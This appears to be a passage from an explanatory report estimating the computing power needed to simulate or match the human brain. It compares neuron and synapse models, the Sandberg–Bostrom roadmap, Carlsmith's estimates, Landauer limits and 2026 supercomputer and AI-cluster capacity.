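The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron described above has one changing quantity, its voltage. When the voltage passes a threshold, the model records a spike and resets. It is a point neuron, meaning it has no shape. Eugene Izhikevich, whose 2004 comparison of neuron models Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, estimated that it needs about 5 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time. It needs so little compute because it leaves out much of what real neurons do, including the bursts of rapid spikes that many of them produce.

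Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable for the neuron's recovery after a spike. He derived the model from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations by keeping the overall pattern of their behaviour and dropping the biophysics. Depending on its four parameters, it can fire regularly, in bursts or in several other ways. By his count, it takes 13 FLOP per millisecond and can show 21 biological features, compared with 3 for integrate-and-fire and 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley.

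The Hodgkin–Huxley model represents a neuron's ion channels. It gives sodium and potassium separate conductances, which change with voltage at rates that Hodgkin and Huxley worked out from experiments on the squid giant axon. A program has to track at least four quantities and evaluate several exponentials at each step, which takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time. The model reproduces the shape of a spike as well as its timing.

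All three treat the neuron as a single point. A compartment model divides it into connected segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and calculates the current that flows between them. Each segment takes roughly as much compute as a whole point neuron. The next table multiplies these amounts of compute by 86 billion neurons, leaving out synapses.

| Neuron model | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
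|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12 million | 10^21 |

Sandberg and Bostrom include a version of the last row in their list of older estimates, but their total is 1.2 × 10^18. They seem to have read 1,200 FLOP per millisecond as 1,200 per second, which makes the result a thousand times too small. The memory figure in the same entry, 1.12 × 10^28 bits, is much too large. The entry assumes fourteen bytes for each of 10^15 compartments, which comes to about 10^17 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the roadmap's range for storage, but it is best ignored.

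The number of compartments matters a great deal. A common rule is to make each one short enough that the voltage differs by only about 5 per cent between neighbours. On a long unbranched fibre, that allows segments of 100 to 200 micrometres, but where a dendrite branches heavily they have to be 10 micrometres or less. Many modellers think ten thousand compartments per neuron, roughly one for each synapse, is far more than they need. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Joseph Carlsmith, who has also estimated the compute needed to match the brain's performance, for the view that two to five compartments are often enough to capture how the dendrites and the cell body affect each other.

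Zanichelli and colleagues point out that even an Izhikevich neuron, which usually takes little compute, can need hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond if the modeller wants high accuracy or uses very small time steps. That is as much as Hodgkin–Huxley. Studies that compare the models disagree about which is the most efficient for a given accuracy. The differences in the table therefore hold for quick, approximate simulations but may shrink for more precise ones.

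Molecular dynamics is more detailed than compartment models because it calculates the forces on individual atoms. Chemists use it to study how a single ion channel lets some particles through and keeps others out. Each step covers about a millionth of a nanosecond, so simulating one second takes about 10^15 steps. The roadmap multiplies this by 10^25 molecules and 1,000 operations per molecule per step to get its estimate of 10^43 operations a second. A typical run covers some nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, while much of what a channel does takes milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic at present to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect molecular dynamics to supply numbers for coarser models instead.

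### Synapses

In most large models, synapses take more compute than neurons. The simplest model of a synapse is a fixed number, and the receiving neuron's current jumps by that amount when a spike arrives. A better model makes the current rise and fall over several milliseconds, usually along a curve called an alpha function. The Tsodyks–Markram model adds short-term change by giving the synapse a pool of resources that each spike uses up and that refills over time, so a recently active synapse has less effect.

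Learning requires lasting changes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. Programs can simulate this with a few extra numbers per synapse, but some models track more than 30 substances in the reactions that cause the change. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that a handful of numbers would cover most of what experimenters have observed. They left open whether a faithful copy of a brain would need to include all the reactions.

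The difference could change the largest term in the multiplication by a factor of ten or more, and that term is also the one about which least is known. Zanichelli and colleagues found far less published work on the compute needed for synapse models than for neuron models, although synapses often account for most of the total.

### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues work out two illustrative cases rather than a single estimate. Their simplified lower bound uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and alpha-function synapses. The more complex case uses five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and Tsodyks–Markram synapses, so it can represent short-term synaptic changes and some of the computation in dendrites. They count the operations in each model's equations and scale up by the number of neurons and synapses in each animal, assuming 16-bit arithmetic.

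Estimates for time-based simulations indicate that one modern graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, could simulate the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* or the brain of a fruit fly. A mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of GPUs. A human brain would need a very large one, though no larger than the biggest existing AI clusters. Memory and the links between chips could make a real simulation much slower than the operation count suggests.

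Event-driven synapses, which are updated only when a spike arrives, reduce the compute requirement by several orders of magnitude for every animal, even in the more complex case, where neurons must still be updated at fixed time steps. The neuron table suggests that this is because synapses require more compute than neurons when both are updated at fixed time steps. Simulating five Hodgkin–Huxley compartments for each of 86 billion neurons requires about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Updating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every 0.1 milliseconds requires 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s for each operation in an update, and a Tsodyks–Markram synapse needs several operations per update.

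Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate the compute needed per mouse neuron, at between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s. This presumably assumes an event-driven simulation, because updating each of a neuron's several thousand synapses every 0.1 milliseconds would alone take tens of millions of FLOP/s. At the same compute per neuron, 86 billion human neurons would need about 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This estimate is crude because human and mouse neurons differ, but it gives an idea of how little compute a spiking simulation of every neuron might need.

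The compute needed could be higher than in either scenario, because both leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulation (the slower chemical signals, such as dopamine, that change how whole circuits behave) and glial cells. Both also divide each neuron into a few compartments, and some researchers think a realistic neuron needs hundreds.

The missing plasticity matters most for general AI, because a brain model whose synapses never change permanently cannot form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom compare such an emulation to a severely confused person with amnesia. It might hold a conversation, but it couldn't learn a new job, so by most definitions it would not be general AI. Adding a simple timing rule would probably multiply the compute needed by a small number, while adding the full chemistry would move the model to level 6 or beyond.

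Simulating neuromodulators may take less compute than expected. They drift through the space between cells, so a program could divide the brain into a grid and track their concentrations in each cube. A brain of 1.4 litres contains about 1.4 × 10^12 cubes with sides of 10 micrometres. Sandberg and Bostrom give 10^18, which would be right for cubes a hundredth as wide. There are about a hundred times fewer cubes than synapses, and the concentrations change slowly. Finding out what the hundreds of different signals do would be the hard part.

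### Estimates that run higher

Some people think that figures like these are far too low because they underrate the single neuron. Stretches of dendrite can produce small spikes of their own, so a neuron may process its inputs in stages before it fires, somewhat like a small network. One way of allowing for this starts with 86 billion neurons and 200 updates a second, and gives each neuron 10,000 synapses and 250 dendritic branches. It multiplies the synapses by the branches, and then by five twice over, so that the five latest states of every synapse and every branch all count:

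8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) ≈ 10^21 FLOP/s

The sum is correct, but there is no clear reason to multiply synapses by branches. Each synapse sits on one branch and doesn't directly affect the other 249. A program can add up the inputs on each branch and then combine the branches, which takes about 10,250 operations instead of 2.5 million. The factors of five are doubtful too. In the integrate-and-fire equation, the current voltage already includes the fading effect of earlier inputs, so the program doesn't have to process them again. With these changes the total falls to about 2 × 10^17, some 6,000 times lower. It would fall further if the program skipped synapses that had received no recent spike. One operation per synapse is too few for most models, so this lower total isn't a good estimate, but it shows that the 10^21 figure depends almost entirely on steps that a programmer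 wouldn't take.

A more defensible way to reach 10^21 FLOP/s is to model every neuron with 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. The disagreement is then about whether simulating a neuron requires that many.

The best-known evidence that single neurons are complicated comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They fed random input patterns to a detailed compartment model of one large neuron from the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The networks needed between five and eight layers to do it well. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond to voltage as well as to the neurotransmitter glutamate. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

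This is good evidence that a neuron does more than add up its inputs, but weaker evidence about how much compute a brain needs. The size of the network measures how hard it is for that kind of network to learn the neuron's behaviour, and a different kind of program might reproduce it with less compute. The network was also trained to match the neuron's complete response to arbitrary input, and nobody knows how much of that response the rest of the brain uses.

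Imitating a part exactly is a different task from doing its job, which is why a program can imitate an old computer without simulating its electric currents. Neuroscientists have struggled for decades to understand the circuits that produce rhythms in brains, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with a sine function in one line. If a neuron is complex mostly because of how biology does simple things with cells, a machine that does the same things needn't reproduce that complexity.

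This reply is persuasive for general AI but much less so for emulation. By definition, an emulation has to reproduce the internal causes at its chosen level, and a modeller who replaces a neuron with something simpler assumes that the simplification makes no difference. A modeller can ignore the currents in a computer because engineers designed its parts and know what they are for. Nobody has a comparable description of what a neuron does, so the claim that most of its detail can be left out is, for now, a reasonable guess.

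Counting molecules gives even higher estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom list a figure of 10^23 FLOP/s based on the philosopher Paul Thagard's 2002 suggestion that the brain might have as many computing elements as protein molecules. Another estimate, 10^28 FLOP/s, treats the building blocks of microtubules as bits that switch every nanosecond. These figures estimate how much activity occurs inside cells. They would estimate what thinking requires only if the molecules performed separate computations that matter to behaviour, which their proponents would have to show.

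*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) gives an estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, near the middle of the usual range. The estimate is based on the paper's own theory that the brain stores and processes information in ball-shaped groups of neurons, and the simulations behind that theory involve fewer than 1,000 neurons. The estimate's precision is not evidence that the theory is right.

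### Why nobody knows the level

How much detail a brain simulation needs is a question about brains, so we can't answer it by building better hardware. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom report that about 200 chemical species take part in changing the strength of a synapse. Many of them may be backups for the same few functions, such as starting a change and then maintaining it, in which case a model would need only a handful of numbers per synapse. That model wouldn't be enough if the species do different things under different conditions, and we can't tell which is true from the number of species alone.

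Making the model as detailed as possible doesn't guarantee a better copy. Each added channel or molecule brings more settings that recordings of normal activity often can't determine, and a detailed model with the wrong settings can be a worse copy than a simple model with the right ones. The detailed model also takes more compute to run, and if it fails, researchers won't be able to tell whether it lacked detail or data.

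The roadmap may also overestimate the compute needed at its higher levels of detail. For proteins and gene activity, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000 updates a second, the same as for voltages. Yet they also say that gene activity changes over minutes or hours, and that a model of it could use much longer steps. If a program updated everything at level 7 once a second, the total would drop from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP/s. But some proteins act within milliseconds, so one update a second would be too few for them. A sensible program would presumably use short steps for fast processes and long ones for slow processes, and it might model some parts of the brain in more detail than others. Nobody has worked out how much compute such a program would need for a whole brain.

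An experiment could answer the question in principle. Researchers would build the most detailed model possible of a small piece of nervous system, check it against the living tissue, and then remove details one at a time until the model's behaviour changed. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest something like this, with a "gold standard" model at the finest resolution available. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies, where it is feasible to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animal.

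The first emulation could need much more compute than later ones, because modellers can't tell what to leave out until they have something that works. The two workshop participants who thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary had this in mind. They expected that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics.

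## Estimates of the compute needed to match a brain's performance

Matching a brain's performance doesn't require simulating its parts, so a program that does the job of a brain region might need fewer operations than the region uses. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, so a brain can't use a method that needs thousands of sequential steps per second, but a computer can. The brain also had to evolve to fit into a skull, run on food and develop from a fairly short genome, and a program doesn't have these constraints. On the other hand, some operations that are easy for a brain may be laborious for a digital chip. Two electric currents add when their paths join, but a chip needs many transistors to add two numbers. If the brain relies heavily on such shortcuts, a program might need more operations than the brain does.

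*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates an amount of compute that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. His training is in philosophy, and he warns that his way of finding experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

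He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge across a river that has only one bridge. Counting the existing bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a more efficient design might use far fewer.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for a computer to match the human brain at cognitive tasks, provided it has the right software, enough memory, and data transfer fast enough to keep its processors busy. He warns that the software may be very hard to create. In his judgement, the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s is under 10 per cent.

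Carlsmith used four methods. The ranges in the table come from his shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's signals | 10^16 to 10^20 |
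| Functional | Image recognition and the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply | At most 7 × 10^21, on certain assumptions |
| Communication | Traffic between neurons | From 10^14 or less to 3 × 10^17 |

### Counting the signals between cells

The mechanistic method starts from the brain's parts, as Sandberg and Bostrom did, but includes only what the brain needs for its tasks. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave out most of the chemistry behind them. He counts the spikes that arrive at synapses and allows some compute for each:

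(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Many older estimates assumed that neurons spike around 100 times a second. Carlsmith prefers a much lower rate because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

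The low figure of one FLOP per spike covers adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 leaves some room above a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modelling how the current rises and fades. He allows up to the same amount again for learning, which makes no difference at this level of precision. Computing when each neuron fires adds a similar amount, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons. The upper figure is enough to run a one-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

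The brain also has other kinds of signal, including slow-moving chemicals and the activity of glial cells. Carlsmith's best guess is that they add little to the compute needed, because most of them are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed than spikes. He cites an estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. It would be odd for neurons to have evolved to use most of the energy if other cells did more of the computation.

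The weak point of these estimates is the choice of what to count. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, the total would be at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. If every neuron needed a deep network like the one Beniaguev, Segev and London trained, the total would be about 10^21 FLOP/s.

The count could also be far too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying the same method to a computer chip. The V100, an Nvidia graphics processor, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's compute in a similar way. In one study Carlsmith cites, about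 ten variables were enough to describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons, which suggests that many neurons do the same work as their neighbours.

He finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones, though he admits that showing an amount is enough is generally easier than showing it is necessary. The chip example is a good reason to distrust the method's upper figures. It doesn't show how much to lower them, because we don't know what most brain circuits are for, as we do with a V100.

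### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method ignores cells. It takes a job that both a piece of nervous tissue and a program can do, and assumes that the rest of the brain would need compute in proportion:

FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for the program ÷ fraction of the brain that does the job

Moravec applied this idea to the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. It does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results along about a million nerve fibres. Strictly it isn't a fraction of the brain, so he compared their sizes. In 1988 he assumed that for each fibre the retina detects edges or motion, which in his experience with robot vision took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections a second, roughly the rate at which people stop being able to tell separate images apart:

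10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

By Moravec's figures, the brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina. He rounded this to 100,000 and so estimated 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

The retina does more than Moravec allowed for. It adapts to huge changes in brightness, anticipates the path of a moving object and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Since Moravec's estimate, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimates the compute for a whole retina at about 10^13 FLOP/s by scaling up a 2019 network trained on salamander cells, and about 10^14 by scaling up a 2017 network trained on primate cells. Both estimates are at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

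The results depend heavily on how one scales up from a few cells. The salamander network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell for one second, and hardly more to predict 2,500 cells, because the cells share every layer except the last. Carlsmith divides that compute among 2,500 cells. If he had used about ten, as in a typical experiment, his figure for the retina would have been some 200 times higher. He says he has no clear idea of the right number of cells to use.

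Predicting the retina's spikes is also closer to simulating the retina than to performing its function. An engineer who wanted a robot to see wouldn't need to reproduce the exact pattern of spikes in a salamander's optic nerve. This may explain much of the gap between the networks and Moravec's edge detectors, although some of it must come from the functions he left out.

The next step, from retina to brain, multiplies the figure by anything from a thousand to a million, depending on what one measures.

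| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the networks' 10^13 to 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 |

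Sandberg objected to scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume, because the two tissues have different structures, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. He also thought evolution has probably fitted more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. If so, scaling by volume overestimates the compute needed to match the brain. But the retina learns less than the rest of the brain, and its signals flow mostly in one direction, so it may be a poor guide to regions where signals loop back and forth.

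### Comparing whole tasks

Carlsmith also applies the functional method to image recognition, using EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and running the network at that rate takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

The visual cortex, which handles signals from the eyes, has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. It also does much more than sort photographs, so Carlsmith has to guess how much of its capacity it spends on anything similar. His middle guess is 1 per cent, which is 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the whole brain. The network also makes mistakes that people don't, and he guesses that fixing them would take 100 times the compute:

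10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Other reasonable guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He calls both guesses "very made-up", and the result is best used as a check on the mechanistic range. An estimate far above 10^17 by this method requires assuming that doing the job of 1 per cent of the primary visual cortex takes over a thousand times as much compute as the network uses.

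In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler similarly compared the compute used by AI systems with the share of the brain that might do the same job. He considered Google's Inception (image classification), Deep Speech 2 (speech recognition) and Google's neural translation system. As a hypothetical example, if a speech system needs 10^11 FLOP/s and speech recognition takes up 1 per cent of the brain, the whole brain corresponds to 10^13 FLOP/s, and a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s is a hundred times more powerful than the brain.

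In all of Drexler's comparisons, a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s outperforms the brain, by a factor of 10 to 1,000. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes him as saying that machines of that class "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain". In 2005, Kurzweil had estimated that matching the brain would take 10^15 calculations per second, based on a simulation of part of the cerebellum. The simulation used about 10^4 calculations per second for each neuron, and he multiplied this by 10^11 neurons.

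Drexler's conclusion is plausible, but his method can only use tasks that programs already do. In 2019 these tasks were narrow, and they may have been the ones best suited to digital computers. If planning a project or writing a legal argument needs more compute per gram of brain than transcribing speech does, his comparisons underestimate the compute needed to match the whole brain.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

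Energy supplies a possible ceiling. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information always uses at least a certain amount of energy, however good the machine. The minimum is

E = k T ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain uses 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so the most it can erase is

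20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Sandberg made the same calculation in 2016 and got a result about twice as high, because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the value the formula gives at body temperature.

An ideal computer that erased one bit per FLOP could therefore perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the brain's energy supply. Under more realistic assumptions, Carlsmith gives about 10^21 FLOP/s for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers and about 10^19 FLOP/s for computers that use current multiplication circuits.

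This is a limit on what a computer can do with 20 watts. It caps the compute needed to match the brain only if the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP the computer would use on the same task. No law of physics guarantees this. In theory, a machine can do very complicated calculations while erasing hardly any bits, for instance by keeping its intermediate results and then running its steps backwards to clear them. A brain that worked like that could do more with 20 watts than the calculated limit allows.

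The brain is unlikely to work that way, since living cells use much more energy than Landauer's principle requires. Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate that synapses and neurons use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing 7 × 10^21 by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second, which is close to the mechanistic range, although a bit is not a FLOP. Several of the experts he consulted were confident that the brain's requirements are far below the limit, and he agrees that they probably don't exceed it. This confidence comes mostly from what biologists know about cells, because Landauer's principle alone can't settle the question.

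### Traffic between neurons

A processor does no useful work while it waits for data, so how fast a machine moves information may partly indicate how much it can compute. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The unit comes from a test for supercomputers, in which the computer simulates a graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, and searches through it. Its score is the number of edges it follows each second.

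Nobody can run the test on a brain, but a brain is already a network of connected points. Grace treated each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge, and used the firing rate of neurons as a stand-in for the unknown rate at synapses:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

AI Impacts, the forecasting project for which Grace made the estimate, converted it from TEPS to FLOP/s using the median ratio among eight supercomputers, which was 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. At that ratio, the brain would perform between 0.9 × 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

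The exchange rate is the doubtful part of the estimate, because AI Impacts hasn't investigated whether brains have a similar one. Supercomputer designers balance calculation and communication to suit their customers, and evolution may have produced a different balance. The estimate also isn't independent of the mechanistic method, because it counts almost the same spikes and then allows about 530 FLOP for each, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. Carlsmith also reports a comparison by Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who thought that the brain's communication capacity was no better than a V100's. If its computing capacity is no better either, the brain performs at most 10^14 FLOP/s, and the low end of AI Impacts' range is at least 90 times higher.

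*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites Levy and Calvert (2021) for the finding that about 95 per cent of neural energy goes on communication and the rest on computation. This suggests that the supercomputers' exchange rate overstates the brain's computation, but the evidence is weak because computers also spend a lot of energy on moving data, and a share of energy can't be converted directly into a number of operations.

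### How papers from 2026 use the figures

Recent papers often use an earlier estimate of the brain's compute as a unit. Sharma estimates how much machine thinking a civilisation could power, measured in human brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each. The paper gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain and attributes the spread to differences in what people count as an operation. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and adding the processing in dendrites, neuromodulators and glial cells raises the figure. Sharma treats the unit as a rough measure and says that 10^16 FLOP/s wouldn't necessarily reproduce a mind.

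Published estimates vary by much more than the hundredfold range Sharma uses, 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, one of the two works Sharma cites for that range, gives figures for different levels of detail that go far above 10^17, and AI Impacts lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28. Even with the narrower range, the world's computing capacity for AI in 2024, which Sharma puts at 1.8 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s, could match anywhere from 18,000 to 11 million brains. Sharma's paper gives 10^5 to 10^7, so its lower figure seems to leave out the possibility that matching a brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

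Shiller's (2026) estimate of the number of digital minds, in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, also depends partly on how much compute each one needs. He defines digital minds as AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, which make them candidates for moral consideration. In one of his two approaches, he projects the total capacity of AI chips, assumes that some share of it runs digital minds, and divides that share by the compute each mind needs. If a mind needs 10^17 FLOP/s rather than 10^15, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. Shiller expects between millions and tens of billions of digital minds over the coming decades, and thinks demand is more likely than compute to limit the number. A digital mind in his sense needn't match a human, so the compute needed for a human brain is only a rough guide to what one would need.

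Researchers often use 10^15 and 10^16, more because they need a number than because anyone has confirmed one. Much of the apparent agreement comes from multiplying similar synapse counts by similar firing rates, so a new paper that uses one of these figures adds little evidence that it is right. Forecasters have also used the 10^15 figure to estimate the total computation in a human lifetime, as a guide to the compute needed for training. AI Impacts says it hasn't substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

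## What supercomputers supply, and the brain simulations run on them

Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, which he thinks is probably enough to match the brain's performance, is the lowest of the four requirements in the table. The other three are Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for simulating the brain's parts: 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a model with ion channels in every segment of every neuron, and 10^25 for one that also tracks metabolism.

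| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | 10^15 | 10^18 | 10^22 | 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (Germany) | 1.0 × 10^18 | Meets it | Just meets it | 10,000 times too slow | 10 million times too slow |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.8 × 10^18 | Meets it | Meets it | 5,500 times too slow | 5.5 million times too slow |
| LineShine (China) | 2.2 × 10^18 | Meets it | Meets it | 4,500 times too slow | 4.5 million times too slow |
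| 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 10^20 | Meets it | Meets it | 100 times too slow | 100,000 times too slow |
| Largest known AI data centre | 1 to 2 × 10^21 | Meets it | Meets it | 5 to 10 times too slow | 5,000 to 10,000 times too slow |

The first three machines are scientific supercomputers. Their speeds come from the November 2026 TOP500 ranking, as given in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, a test called Linpack. The other two rows show peak 16-bit speeds, which the chips would reach only if all their arithmetic units were always busy. LineShine reaches 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s on a test that mixes precisions.

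The last row is an inference from figures by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), Epoch's two largest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the computing power of 2.12 million H100s. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so the larger site, which must have at least half of the combined power, has at least 10^21 FLOP/s. All the big sites that Epoch tracks have the combined power of 15.8 million H100s, or 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That would be enough for the ion-channel model, but the sites are too far apart to exchange data quickly enough to work as one machine.

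On paper, a single H100 meets the lowest requirement and every machine in the table meets the requirement for a spiking network, but no machine meets the other two requirements.

### How quickly the gaps could close

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the speed of the leading AI machines was growing 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the time needed to close a gap is

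years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(2.5)

On this trend, the leading machine's computing power grows 100-fold in five years and 100,000-fold in about twelve and a half. The first cluster of about 100,000 H100s, xAI's original Colossus, started up in 2024, so the leading machine would reach 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2029 and 10^25 in about 2037. The largest site in late 2026 is at least ten times as powerful as the original Colossus, which is slightly ahead of the trend.

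The trend may not hold for another decade. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost and power needs of leading machines were roughly doubling every year. They projected that the leading machine of 2030 would need nine gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. It would be hard to supply the power for three or four more doublings.

Scientific supercomputers are growing much more slowly. The combined speed of the TOP500 machines rose by only 4.4 per cent in the six months to November 2026, and the top ten didn't change. At that pace, a hundredfold increase would take more than fifty years. Tom's Hardware and ITPro attribute the slowdown to AI companies, which are buying most of the best chips. The machines best suited to brain simulation may therefore be in commercial data centres and in use for other work.

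Sandberg and Bostrom's dates, given earlier, were for a laboratory with $1 million to spend on processing. On their faster trend, the laboratory could have afforded a real-time spiking network in 2019, but $1 million still buys only about 33 H100s at roughly $30,000 each. Their combined peak is 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about a thirtieth of the requirement. The slower trend's date of 2042 now looks too late, because the price of computing would only have to halve about once every three years to meet that date, and the price has recently fallen faster. The dates matter mainly for ordinary laboratories, because a government can spend several hundred million dollars on one machine. Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026) counts five publicly verified supercomputers that exceed 10^18 FLOP/s.

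### Power

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, El Capitan 29.7 and JUPITER 15.8. The brain draws about 20 watts, so JUPITER uses as much power as 790,000 brains and LineShine as much as 2.1 million. JUPITER is the most energy-efficient of the five exascale machines (those that exceed 10^18 FLOP/s), as its operator, Forschungszentrum Jülich, notes in *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*.

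The brain's efficiency advantage over computers depends on how much compute it takes to match the brain. If it takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain provides the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per watt. JUPITER provides 6.3 × 10^10, about 800 times less. An H100, which draws up to 700 watts, provides about 1.4 × 10^12 at 16 bits, about 35 times less than the brain. If matching the brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s instead, both gaps are a thousand times larger.

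High power consumption makes a simulated brain expensive to run, but not impossible. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a simulation that occupied the whole of JUPITER would use about $14 million of electricity a year. That is a lot to pay for one worker, even if the simulation worked as well as a person. A program that matched a person while running on a single H100 would use about $600 of electricity a year.

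### Why peak speed misleads

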